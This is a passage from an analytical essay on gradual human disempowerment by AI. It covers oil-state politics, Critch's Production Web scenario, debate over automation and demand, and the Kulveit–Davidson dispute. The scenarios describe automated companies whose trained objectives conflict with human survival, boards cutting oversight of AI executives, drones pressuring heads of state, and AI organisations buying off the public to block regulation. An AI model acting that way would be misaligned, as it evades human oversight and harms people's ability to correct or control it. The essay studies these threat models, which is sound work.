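| United States | 8.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| Ireland | 21.5 | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| Norway | 28.8 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| Colombia | 32.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

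The OECD average is far from an oil state's, and recent changes have mostly moved it further away. Corporate tax fell from 3.9 to 3.8 per cent of GDP between 2022 and 2023. Provisional figures for 2024 show that total tax revenue reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP, while personal income tax grew relative to GDP in 28 of 36 countries and social security contributions in 26. The OECD (2025) explains that governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. Corporate tax grew from 2.1 per cent of GDP in 1965 to 3.8 per cent in 2023, but personal income tax and social security contributions together grew from 11.3 to 17 per cent over the same period.

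Corporate tax averaged 17.3 per cent of tax revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). Poorer countries rely more on companies for revenue, so a high corporate tax share can have causes unrelated to machines replacing workers.

Drago and Laine's own examples show a more serious problem with the sign. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get a similar share of their revenue from resources. Norway's living standards are among the highest in the world, while an estimated 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Governments evidently do not always neglect their people once the share passes about 30 per cent. The share may show how exposed a government is to the temptation to neglect them, but what it does seems to depend on its institutions.

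Norway is also less reassuring than it looks. Personal income tax and social security contributions came to about 19 per cent of its GDP in 2023, slightly more than the OECD average of 17 per cent. Norwegians work and pay tax much as other Europeans do, and the government receives oil money in addition. Norway shows that a strong democracy can manage oil wealth, but it has never had to do without its people's work.

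Taxes on labour would be a more direct measure than taxes on companies, but personal income tax covers dividends and capital gains as well as wages, so revenue could hold up for a while even as wages fell. The OECD's final figures also appear about a year and a half after the year they describe, so the warning might come late if automation were fast.

The comparison with oil also fails for countries that have no large AI companies. Saudi Arabia can do without taxes on wages because it has oil. A country whose workers lost their jobs to AI systems owned abroad would lose the tax on those wages and might get little corporate tax in return. Its government might want to support its people but be unable to pay for it.

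### Does oil make countries less democratic?

If the analogy holds, oil money should make governments less answerable to their people. Political scientists call this the political resource curse and have argued about it for 25 years.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less democratic. Ross suggested several possible reasons. Governments with oil can spend freely on supporters, pay for larger security forces, and keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually favour democracy.

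The argument about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where demands for representation grew as kings tried to raise more money. Parts of the Middle East seem to fit it. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after oil was discovered, and in Jordan a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation had produced demands for accountability in the region. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there but not pressure for democracy.

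Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil states may have been autocratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found only eight where democracy tended to decline as resource income grew, 19 where it tended to increase, and 26 with no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

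Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion for the period after about 1980. Haber and Menaldo had compared oil states with their own past, and many of those states did become somewhat more democratic. But countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years. The two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without oil did so more than twice as often as oil states.

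Andersen and Ross think the change came from who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, the governments' share rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The estimated effect on democracy is modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale over five years, depending on whether the calculation dates the change to 1980 or 1984.

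Oil did not noticeably hinder democracy when private companies collected most of the profit. Governments may likewise collect little of the profit from AI. In that case, the oil states would be a poor guide to how governments behave, and AI companies would hold the power that oil money gave to rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become rentiers themselves.

Later research has not settled the dispute. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* isolates the effect of oil by using differences in geology, which no government can choose. It finds that oil production holds back democracy and the state's capacity to tax but raises GDP per person. Smith and Waldner, however, find the curse almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They consider the small states there a misleading sample because of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that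 survived. The curse disappears from their results once they correct for this bias. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that Guyana's recent large oil discoveries have not fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

Researchers agree more about autocracies. According to Ross (2015), there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on a general curse but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Andersen and Ross add that oil has, on average, had no effect on countries that were already democratic. The research thus supports Drago and Laine's fear much better for people who live under autocrats than for democracies.

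### Income that does not run out

Oil production eventually declines, which gives a rare chance to see what happens when rulers lose their independent income. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries where production had fallen for at least ten years after a peak. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy protests became more common.

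These countries remained much less democratic than those without oil, and the authors are cautious about cause and effect. Still, the result suggests that people can recover some influence when the money runs short. Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out as oil does, so people might never regain influence this way. Rulers would also have less reason to prepare for a future in which they needed their people. Saudi Arabia is now trying to build up other industries, which Drago and Laine connect with its attempts to reform its treatment of women.

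Income from AI could shrink for other reasons, though. Oil is profitable because deposits are scarce and their owners can keep others out. If many companies sold similar AI systems, competition would cut their profits and the taxes on them. The income would last only if a few companies or governments kept control of something scarce, such as the best models, chips or energy.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

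An oil ruler still needs people to run the government and put down revolts. Eibl and Hertog count defection by the security forces among the main risks of repression, and that risk helps make welfare attractive to a frightened ruler. Andersen and colleagues similarly say that oil governments spend heavily to buy the army's loyalty. In the countries they studied, state violence did not increase as protests grew after the oil peak, which they take to mean that the governments were unable or unwilling to crack down.

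Automated soldiers and police would remove much of that restraint. They would need no pay and have no relatives in the crowd, and they could not change sides unless someone took control of them. AI could also replace the officials whose cooperation a ruler needs to collect taxes or carry out arrests. The danger would be greatest if the machines did exactly what they were told, so people could lose their leverage even if the AI were not misaligned. A system that refused an order to fire on protesters might protect people better than an obedient one.

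Oman's example would then offer little hope. In any case, Drago and Laine doubt that concessions won by threats are stable, because a ruler who survives the threat could return to repression. Oman is evidence against this, since its public services have outlasted the rebellion by decades. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting welfare gives opponents something to rally around, but that protection also depends on the ruler having reason to fear them.

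New weapons have shifted this balance in both directions before. Drago and Laine cite research on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it, and on iron, which later armed whole infantries and spread power more widely. Cheap drones might arm rebels as well as governments, but a drone force that depended on scarce chips and large data centres would favour whoever owned them.

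### Neglect of the many by a few

Obiang's circle profited from Equatorial Guinea's oil, and Qaboos kept his throne by sharing Oman's. In both countries, some people remained firmly in charge while others depended on their decisions. The oil states therefore provide evidence about power concentration, but not about how all people, rulers included, might lose control to machines. Drago and Laine also expect the powerful actors in their argument to remain under human control, at least for a while.

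Omanis also gained schools and clinics but not the power to replace their ruler. This is close to relative disempowerment, because they were much better off but had little say in how long that would last. Disempowerment was closer to absolute for most people in Equatorial Guinea.

Neglect of this kind could kill enough people to count as a global catastrophe if it spread to most countries. About 130 million children are born each year. If 109 of every thousand died, as in Equatorial Guinea in 2010, instead of 9, as in Oman, 13 million more children would die every year. Bostrom and Ćirković's book gives 10 million deaths as a rough minimum for a global catastrophe. The research on oil does not suggest that most governments would behave like Obiang's. Established democracies have mostly handled oil without turning against their people, but none of them has yet had an army and a civil service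 that could run without their people's work.

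## The Production Web: companies that trade without people

The Production Web is a fictional scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and even their owners lose control of them. In the oil states, by contrast, rulers still decided who got the money. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, tells four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and humanity dies out in all of them. He wants to show how this could happen without any one person or AI system being mainly responsible.

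### From management software to a shortage of oxygen

The first version begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry use it to replace managers, and sometimes chief executives. Automated companies close deals faster, so those that keep people in charge fall behind and have to automate too.

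The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities then start trading among themselves. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls this group the production web, and it can operate with no input from outside companies. The companies still employ people at this stage, but one of them then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

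Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its industry. People outside the web do well at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors learn little about what they are doing. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

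Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then nobody can stop the companies, because their facilities are everywhere, are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Because machines do not need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, these gradually run out.

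Critch covers this last stage in a couple of sentences, and it is the least developed part of the story. It is easy to imagine people losing farmland and fresh water, since industry already competes with them for both. Using up the oxygen in the atmosphere would take industry on a far larger scale than today's.

### Changing who automates first

The other versions change who does what:

| Version | What automates first | Why governments fail to stop it |
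|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Auditors cannot follow the companies' payments, and cheap goods make harm hard to prove |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management, followed by some of the banks | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the others relax theirs |
| 1d | Deal-making, by software organisations that run themselves | Events take little more than a year, and free houses and food make the organisations popular |

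Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it does not matter who walks in front. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going because companies that automate slowly lose business to those that automate quickly, whichever jobs are automated first.

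Engineers could fix or switch off a few badly designed AI systems, but if competition caused the harm, other companies would take over the work and continue it in the same way. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on ways for companies and countries to agree on limits, as well as on making each system safe.

However, the four versions are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because governments fall behind in all of them. Critch varies who automates first and how governments fall behind, and he writes that the details of their failure do not matter as long as it happens eventually. The stories therefore illustrate that the order of automation might not matter, but they give little reason to think that regulation would fail.

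The idea has forerunners. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" in 2016 for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually stops serving human values. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world in which AI gets very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while people lose what they actually want, such as safety. Critch adds trade between companies, which explains how such an economy could keep itself supplied.

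### Where the proceeds go

The main objection to the story is that companies have owners. An AI system that does what shareholders want would pay them the proceeds, or at least hand over the money when asked. A fully automated company could do this while trading with other automated companies and producing at the lowest possible cost. Shareholders running out of food and clean water would presumably ask for them. If the companies ignored these requests, critics say, the AI systems would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and competition between companies would add little to the explanation.

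Critch argues that entities which only reinvest outgrow those which spend on human ends. A board that regularly checks what its automated chief executive is doing slows the company down, so it tells the system to check in less often, even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may even forbid one. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so on his account a company drifts a little further from what people want each time its board reduces oversight.

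The effect of reinvestment depends on how much the owners spend. Suppose that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner reinvests, and that a company which reinvests everything grows 10,000-fold. Over the same period, an owner who reinvests 95 per cent becomes about 6,300 times as rich. An owner who reinvests only 25 per cent becomes ten times as rich, so their wealth relative to the company's falls to a thousandth of what it was at the start.

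Neither owner is poor. The second has lost a great deal of relative power, but the first has kept most of her position while spending far more than before. Supporting everyone would also become a small expense. If the world economy grew 10,000-fold and prices stayed the same, today's output would be 0.01 per cent of the new total. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worries about the early period, when each step away from human control brings an advantage too small to alarm regulators, but the steps add up.

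Reinvestment alone therefore does not produce the ending. The companies would also have to deprive people of what they need, by outbidding them for land and energy, ignoring their property rights or destroying things that nobody owns. The last could happen even if every company obeyed its shareholders. A company that pollutes a river may raise its share price while poisoning some of its shareholders, and each company adds too little to the damage for its own shareholders to gain much by stopping it. But governments have often dealt with this problem through environmental law.

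Critch's answer thus also requires that governments not intervene. The critics doubt this, because a few countries control most of the world's wealth and weapons, and they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than the threat of extinction. If these governments had honest AI advisers, they would hear about the danger in time. Critch was less confident that governments would prevent the disaster. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance this century that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3 per cent that a single actor would take over the world.

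The critics have the stronger argument about misalignment. In Critch's text, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, and people discover too late that these objectives conflict with human survival. In version 1d, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal, which looks much like a bid for power. The story still shows that misaligned systems can do great harm without a common plan, and that competition gives companies a reason to deploy systems before anyone has checked them properly.

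### Would automation stop for lack of buyers?

A more familiar objection is that companies need customers. If nobody earns wages, nobody can buy the goods, so automation should stop long before companies replace everyone.

One reason to doubt this is that a company that replaces a worker bears little of the resulting loss in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms whose workers also buy its products. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same work for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay from other jobs or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry then loses $35 a day in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50, and its nine rivals lose the rest.

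Each task is harder to automate than the last, so firms may stop before they have automated everything. Even then, in this example, the ten firms automate almost twice as much as would maximise their combined profit. If AI costs $80 instead of $30, replacing the worker saves a firm $20 but costs the industry $35 in sales. All ten firms would be better off if none of them replaced the worker, but each still gains by doing so. A monopolist would keep the worker, because it would bear the whole loss. Falling sales therefore do little to slow automation in a competitive industry, even if every firm foresees them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that it costs other firms, which in the first example is $31.50.

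In the basic model, owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spend some of their extra profit on these products, the losses shrink. Because goods also get cheaper, a fall in dollar sales can overstate the fall in what people consume.

### The "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

The best-known version of the argument about demand is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo by investors, dated June 2028. Citrini Research wrote it with Alap Shah and published it on 22 February 2026. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. Citrini and Shah call it a scenario, not a prediction.

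In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Laid-off workers spend less or take worse jobs, where they push down other people's pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales and automate more to protect their profits, in a loop with "no natural brake". Citrini Research call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people, because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

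The damage spreads to finance because lenders had counted on those salaries. Software companies default on loans that life insurers helped to fund, and investors start to doubt the $13 trillion of American home mortgages. Labour's share of GDP falls from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent, and federal revenue runs 12 per cent below forecast just as more people need support.

Share prices fell on the Monday after publication. The S&P 500 lost 1 per cent, according to The Edge Singapore, and American Express, which the memo names as a casualty, lost more than 6.5 per cent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the food delivery company DoorDash, another of the memo's examples, closed 6.6 per cent lower. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction may have partly caused a market dip for the first time. Investors were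 also worried about tariffs that day, and IBM's fall of 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, followed an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that its coding tool could help modernise old software that runs mainly on IBM machines. The market's reaction shows how nervous investors were, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

Most economists who replied to the memo thought its economics was wrong. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Krugman accepted that people who lose from AI would spend less. But he argued that if AI makes companies much more productive, prices fall and everyone else can afford more, so total demand need not drop. He allowed one exception, in which the losers might be deep in debt and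 have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence of that. He could also think of no case in which a new technology had caused a general crisis by disrupting industries. The memo's passages on mortgages and software loans describe something close to Krugman's exception, so they are the part of the scenario most worth checking against real data.

The trading firm Citadel Securities objected that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital never spend their profits. The firm's report argued that owners would instead reinvest the profits, distribute them, pay tax on them or spend them, according to Fortune (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The firm also argued that rapid automation would slow itself by raising the price of computing power, since companies would keep people wherever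 computing cost more than wages.

Other commentators were milder. Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* welcomed the memo as a thought experiment but said it overstated the likely costs to the economy. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* argued that AI might take people's jobs without crashing the economy, and that governments know how to respond to a crash.

Even if events followed the memo exactly, the result would fall well short of a general loss of economic participation. Almost nine in ten American workers would still have a job, and wages would still make up nearly half of GDP. The United States recovered from similar unemployment in the 1980s. The memo argues that this time would be different because AI would also do the new jobs, but its figures describe a deep recession.

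### Production for owners, states and other machines

In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen rejected the idea that AGI would create a shortage of demand. He relied on Say's Law, the principle that producing goods generates the income to buy them. If AI produces far more, somebody receives the money, and prices fall until the goods sell. He added that AI companies can earn billions from a flood of goods only if most people can afford to buy plenty of them.

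The first part of Cowen's argument answers Citrini Research well, but the second part does not follow from the first. Say's Law implies that the output will have buyers, but not that those buyers will be people. In the Production Web, a mining company sells to a robot maker, which sells to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. Cowen himself says that the economy would keep going whether or not people liked the resulting distribution of income.

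Economies have grown before without workers buying much more. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. In the American war economy of 1944, workers' own spending did not drive growth either. These precedents are only partial, because people still did the work.

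An economy with few wage earners could therefore keep producing for owners, governments and companies buying more machines. AI systems might eventually become buyers in their own right. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility of AI systems owning property and choosing what to consume, in which case total output would also reflect their preferences. It also notes that energy use, military strength and chip production could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

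The mix of goods would change. The ships and warehouses that now supply people with coffee, an example from Kulveit and colleagues, could handle parts for data centres instead. The economists' case against a crash therefore removes one reason for comfort, because if total demand holds up, companies have no need to stop automating when their former workers can no longer buy anything.

Money to invest could run short even if buyers did not. Building robots and data centres takes savings, and some of those savings come from workers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for its own expansion. Their model treats AI as artificial labour, which does the work of people but, like a machine, has an owner and can be multiplied through investment. Automation reaches what they call breakaway when

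savings from capital income + savings from artificial labour's income ≥ the investment needed to maintain and extend automation.

In a made-up example, workers receive 40 units of income a year and owners of machines and AI receive 60. Workers save 5 per cent and owners 40 per cent, which gives 2 and 24 units. If continued automation costs 25 units a year, it still depends on workers' savings. Now suppose companies automate further, total income drops to 99, and 66 of that goes to owners. Owners then save 26.4 units, so their savings alone can pay for automation even if its cost has risen to 26. Breakaway can therefore come closer while the economy shrinks, because income has moved to people who save a larger share of it.

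Before breakaway, very fast automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help to finance it. After breakaway, this limit disappears, but people can still earn wages. Workers in the example still receive 33 units, and Edhan and Hellman find that more artificial labour can raise total wages if it is a poor enough substitute for people. Breakaway also doesn't change ownership, so people could still receive all the profits through shares or public ownership.

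### When people can no longer shut the companies down

Critch's scenario reaches its threshold when automated companies can run without anything from people and people can no longer shut them down. These two conditions could arise at different times.

To run without people, companies would need machines to do the physical work as well as the management. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes machines that extract raw materials, make parts, assemble robots and build new factories, power plants and chips. In its account, AI systems direct human workers at first, and need human-shaped robots because most equipment suits human bodies. During that period, workers could still halt production. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that once machines can sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity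 loses the leverage it has through trade. No single company or government would have chosen this outcome.

Much earlier, people might lose the ability to shut the companies down because they depend on them. An electricity grid still needs thousands of workers, but no government could switch off its country's electricity for a month without causing many deaths. In version 1c, some people ask their governments to close the production web, and the governments find they could do it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive.

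As long as people and automated companies need each other, people can bargain, as electricity workers can today. The danger is that the companies could stop needing people while people still need the companies. A falling labour share would be a poor guide to how close this was, because a few thousand irreplaceable workers, in chip factories for example, might earn a tiny part of national income and still be able to bring the companies to a halt. Better indicators would be which supplies automated companies still had to buy from businesses that employ people, and whether farms and waterworks could operate without the automated companies.

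In Critch's story, the public has the most power to reverse the process when few people would want to, because goods are getting cheaper and dismissed workers are leaving with generous payments. In version 1d, the automated organisations give homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from asking for regulation.

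## The gradual disempowerment argument of 2025

Critch's story is about companies. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument that also covered states and culture. They described a process of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work, without any AI system having to seize power. David Krueger, Critch's coauthor on *ARCHES*, was one of the six authors. In *Position*, a version for a machine learning conference that July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) stated the conclusion in the subtitle, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". They were more careful in the abstract, where they wrote only that the process "could" end in an existential catastrophe.

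### The premises

The table restates the paper's six claims as premises, splits the sixth in two, and adds a premise about permanence, which the conclusion requires but the six claims don't include.

| | Premise | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. | Examples from history |
| 2 | They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they need people's work and thought. | Argument from history and social science |
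| 3 | If they need people less, people lose influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want. | Argument, with oil states as a precedent |
| 4 | Where these systems already reward harm to people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. | Examples |
| 5 | Failure in one system makes failure in the others worse. | General argument, with examples |
| 6 | If the systems fail together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. | Imagined scenarios |
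| 7 | People will not get that ability back. | Mostly assumption |
| 8 | They may even be unable to stay alive. | Scenarios for shortages, assumption for extinction |

The argument depends most on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people use on purpose, through votes, strikes and boycotts, from the influence they have because others need them. They think the second kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in August 2025.

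States have needed clerks and judges as well as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI rather than people drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI system to explain them.

Culture here means beliefs, habits and art, which spread from person to person. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out, which limited the damage it could do. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep such a belief going even if it harmed every person who held it.

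The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

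History supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. Being needed has often kept people alive without giving them any say. Slave owners depended on their slaves' work, and the North Korean government, as Duvenaud points out, has to feed its farmers and soldiers. If people stopped being useful, one limit on how badly governments treat them would disappear, but governments would not necessarily treat them badly.

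### Four pressures to replace people

None of this happens unless organisations actually replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect that in the economy.

One is competition, which works as it does in the Production Web. AI is also easy to copy. A hospital that needs another surgeon waits years for someone to train, but a company with one good AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way.

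The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and contribute to social security for human workers, but it imposes few equivalent costs on the use of AI systems. If a company pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year plus $8,000 in payroll taxes and insurance, it would save $3,000 a year by switching to an AI system that does the same work for $55,000, even though the system costs more than the bookkeeper's salary.

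Finally, people may stop investing in skills before machines can replace them. A student who expects AI to translate perfectly in five years has little reason to learn Japanese to work as a translator, and an agency has little reason to train her. If enough people think this way, clients will run short of translators and turn to machines, even if the machines are worse than everyone expected. The paper describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle. But a shortage of translators would raise their pay and attract new ones, so the cycle would continue only if students doubted that the higher pay would last long enough to cover the cost of their training.

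Governments and individuals also face pressure to adopt AI. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economic planning may fall behind one that does not. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot get from one another. Once most of someone's friends and colleagues use AI to communicate, avoiding it becomes difficult.

### Why failure would spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which social systems correct one another, such as regulation of companies and pressure on governments from voters and public opinion, can carry bad influence as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI, so the firms that gain most from automation also influence what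 people read about it.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and hear. More direct democracy would give voters more control over the state, but also give more power to whoever shaped their opinions.

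Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied AI-enabled coups, wrote a detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the discussion below it, he asks why the three systems, which start out in good order, would not keep one another that way. This is a serious gap in the argument, because if the links carry good and bad influence equally well, they do not by themselves explain why things should get worse. Even the tobacco example includes good influence, since governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted their advertising. The argument therefore has to rely on the pressures to automate, which push all three systems in the same direction.

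### Permanence and extinction

An existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss, and the paper offers the least support for this step of its argument. It notes that even the cruellest governments and ideologies of the past relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and that these systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that limit, but this would eliminate only one route to recovery. People might still recover through an election, a split among the powerful or a breakdown of the machines.

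In the paper's summary, Kulveit and colleagues then use permanence as a premise, arguing that the loss "could plausibly lead to human extinction" because it would be "global and permanent" and people need a lot of resources to flourish. They give more of an argument for "global" than for "permanent". They expect countries that hold back from AI to lose ground, so the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

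In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud fills in some of the missing steps towards extinction. He expects a possibly long period in which people live comfortably, with cheap goods and excellent services, while the machine economy grows to hundreds or thousands of times the present size. An economy that grew by 25 per cent a year would be a thousand times as large after 31 years. Eventually land, energy or something else runs short, and keeping people alive starts to seem extravagant. An acre that supports 10 to 100 people could instead power millions of simulated beings, whom the government might consider more deserving. Duvenaud thinks an ordinary land tax could be enough to push people out.

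The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources available in space, so an AI civilisation could leave people a share while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud replied that this depends on whether anyone can promise it on behalf of everybody. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might protect the jungle, but if the city grows house by house, there is always a neighbour who wants the next piece of land. He also said he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent share of the wealth.

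### Davidson: misaligned AI or a few people in charge

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, with some people still firmly in control. He accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned, but guesses that they are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The absolute risk of these scenarios therefore depends on how likely the other dangers are. If the probability of those dangers were 20 per cent, the remaining scenarios would still have a probability of 2 per cent.

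Davidson grants that most people could lose their influence along with their work. But a few countries lead in AI and a small number of companies build it, so he counts only dozens of people with formal control. If alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful AI adviser where events are heading. Davidson cannot see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would then all end up powerless. He argues that they are few enough to negotiate and would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had gained.

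He makes a similar point about culture. He expects people to go on owning the machines, so even if machines produced nearly all culture, people with money would still decide what to consume. Those who let AI entertainment ruin them would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who did well. He also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. If AI were wiser than people and acted in their interests, he argues, insisting on human decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them.

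Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that whether gradual disempowerment requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the danger remains without misalignment or power concentration if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. But gradual disempowerment does require misalignment, almost by definition, if aligned AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. The first meaning is closer to ordinary usage. The disagreement is not only about definitions, because Davidson answered that even under the first meaning he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

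Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top of large institutions really control them, and compares these leaders to the British monarch. Kings once set customs charges and spent the proceeds. The customs office, which has existed in some form since about the thirteenth century, is now called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no real say in it. An AI system that served the US government as an institution might similarly leave officials to approve whatever it proposed. One that served the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

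Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. On this reading, the monarchy's loss of power is a better precedent for an open takeover than for a gradual one. Davidson asked what would make a government's AI loyal to the institution rather than to the people running it, and why those people would not notice and change its goals. Kulveit's example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it does not answer Davidson's question.

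Duvenaud gives a better example, clickbait, in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says that many viewers regret watching it and many producers know it is poor, but producers who make something better lose their audience. Giving every producer a perfectly aligned AI system would not change what the market rewards, so competition between producers would still cause harm. However, wasted evenings are far less serious than the loss of all influence, and governments could regulate the worst clickbait.

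Davidson's case relies heavily on truthful advisers, and the authors gave several reasons why good advice might not be enough:

- Leaders often choose bad advisers now, when better ones are available.
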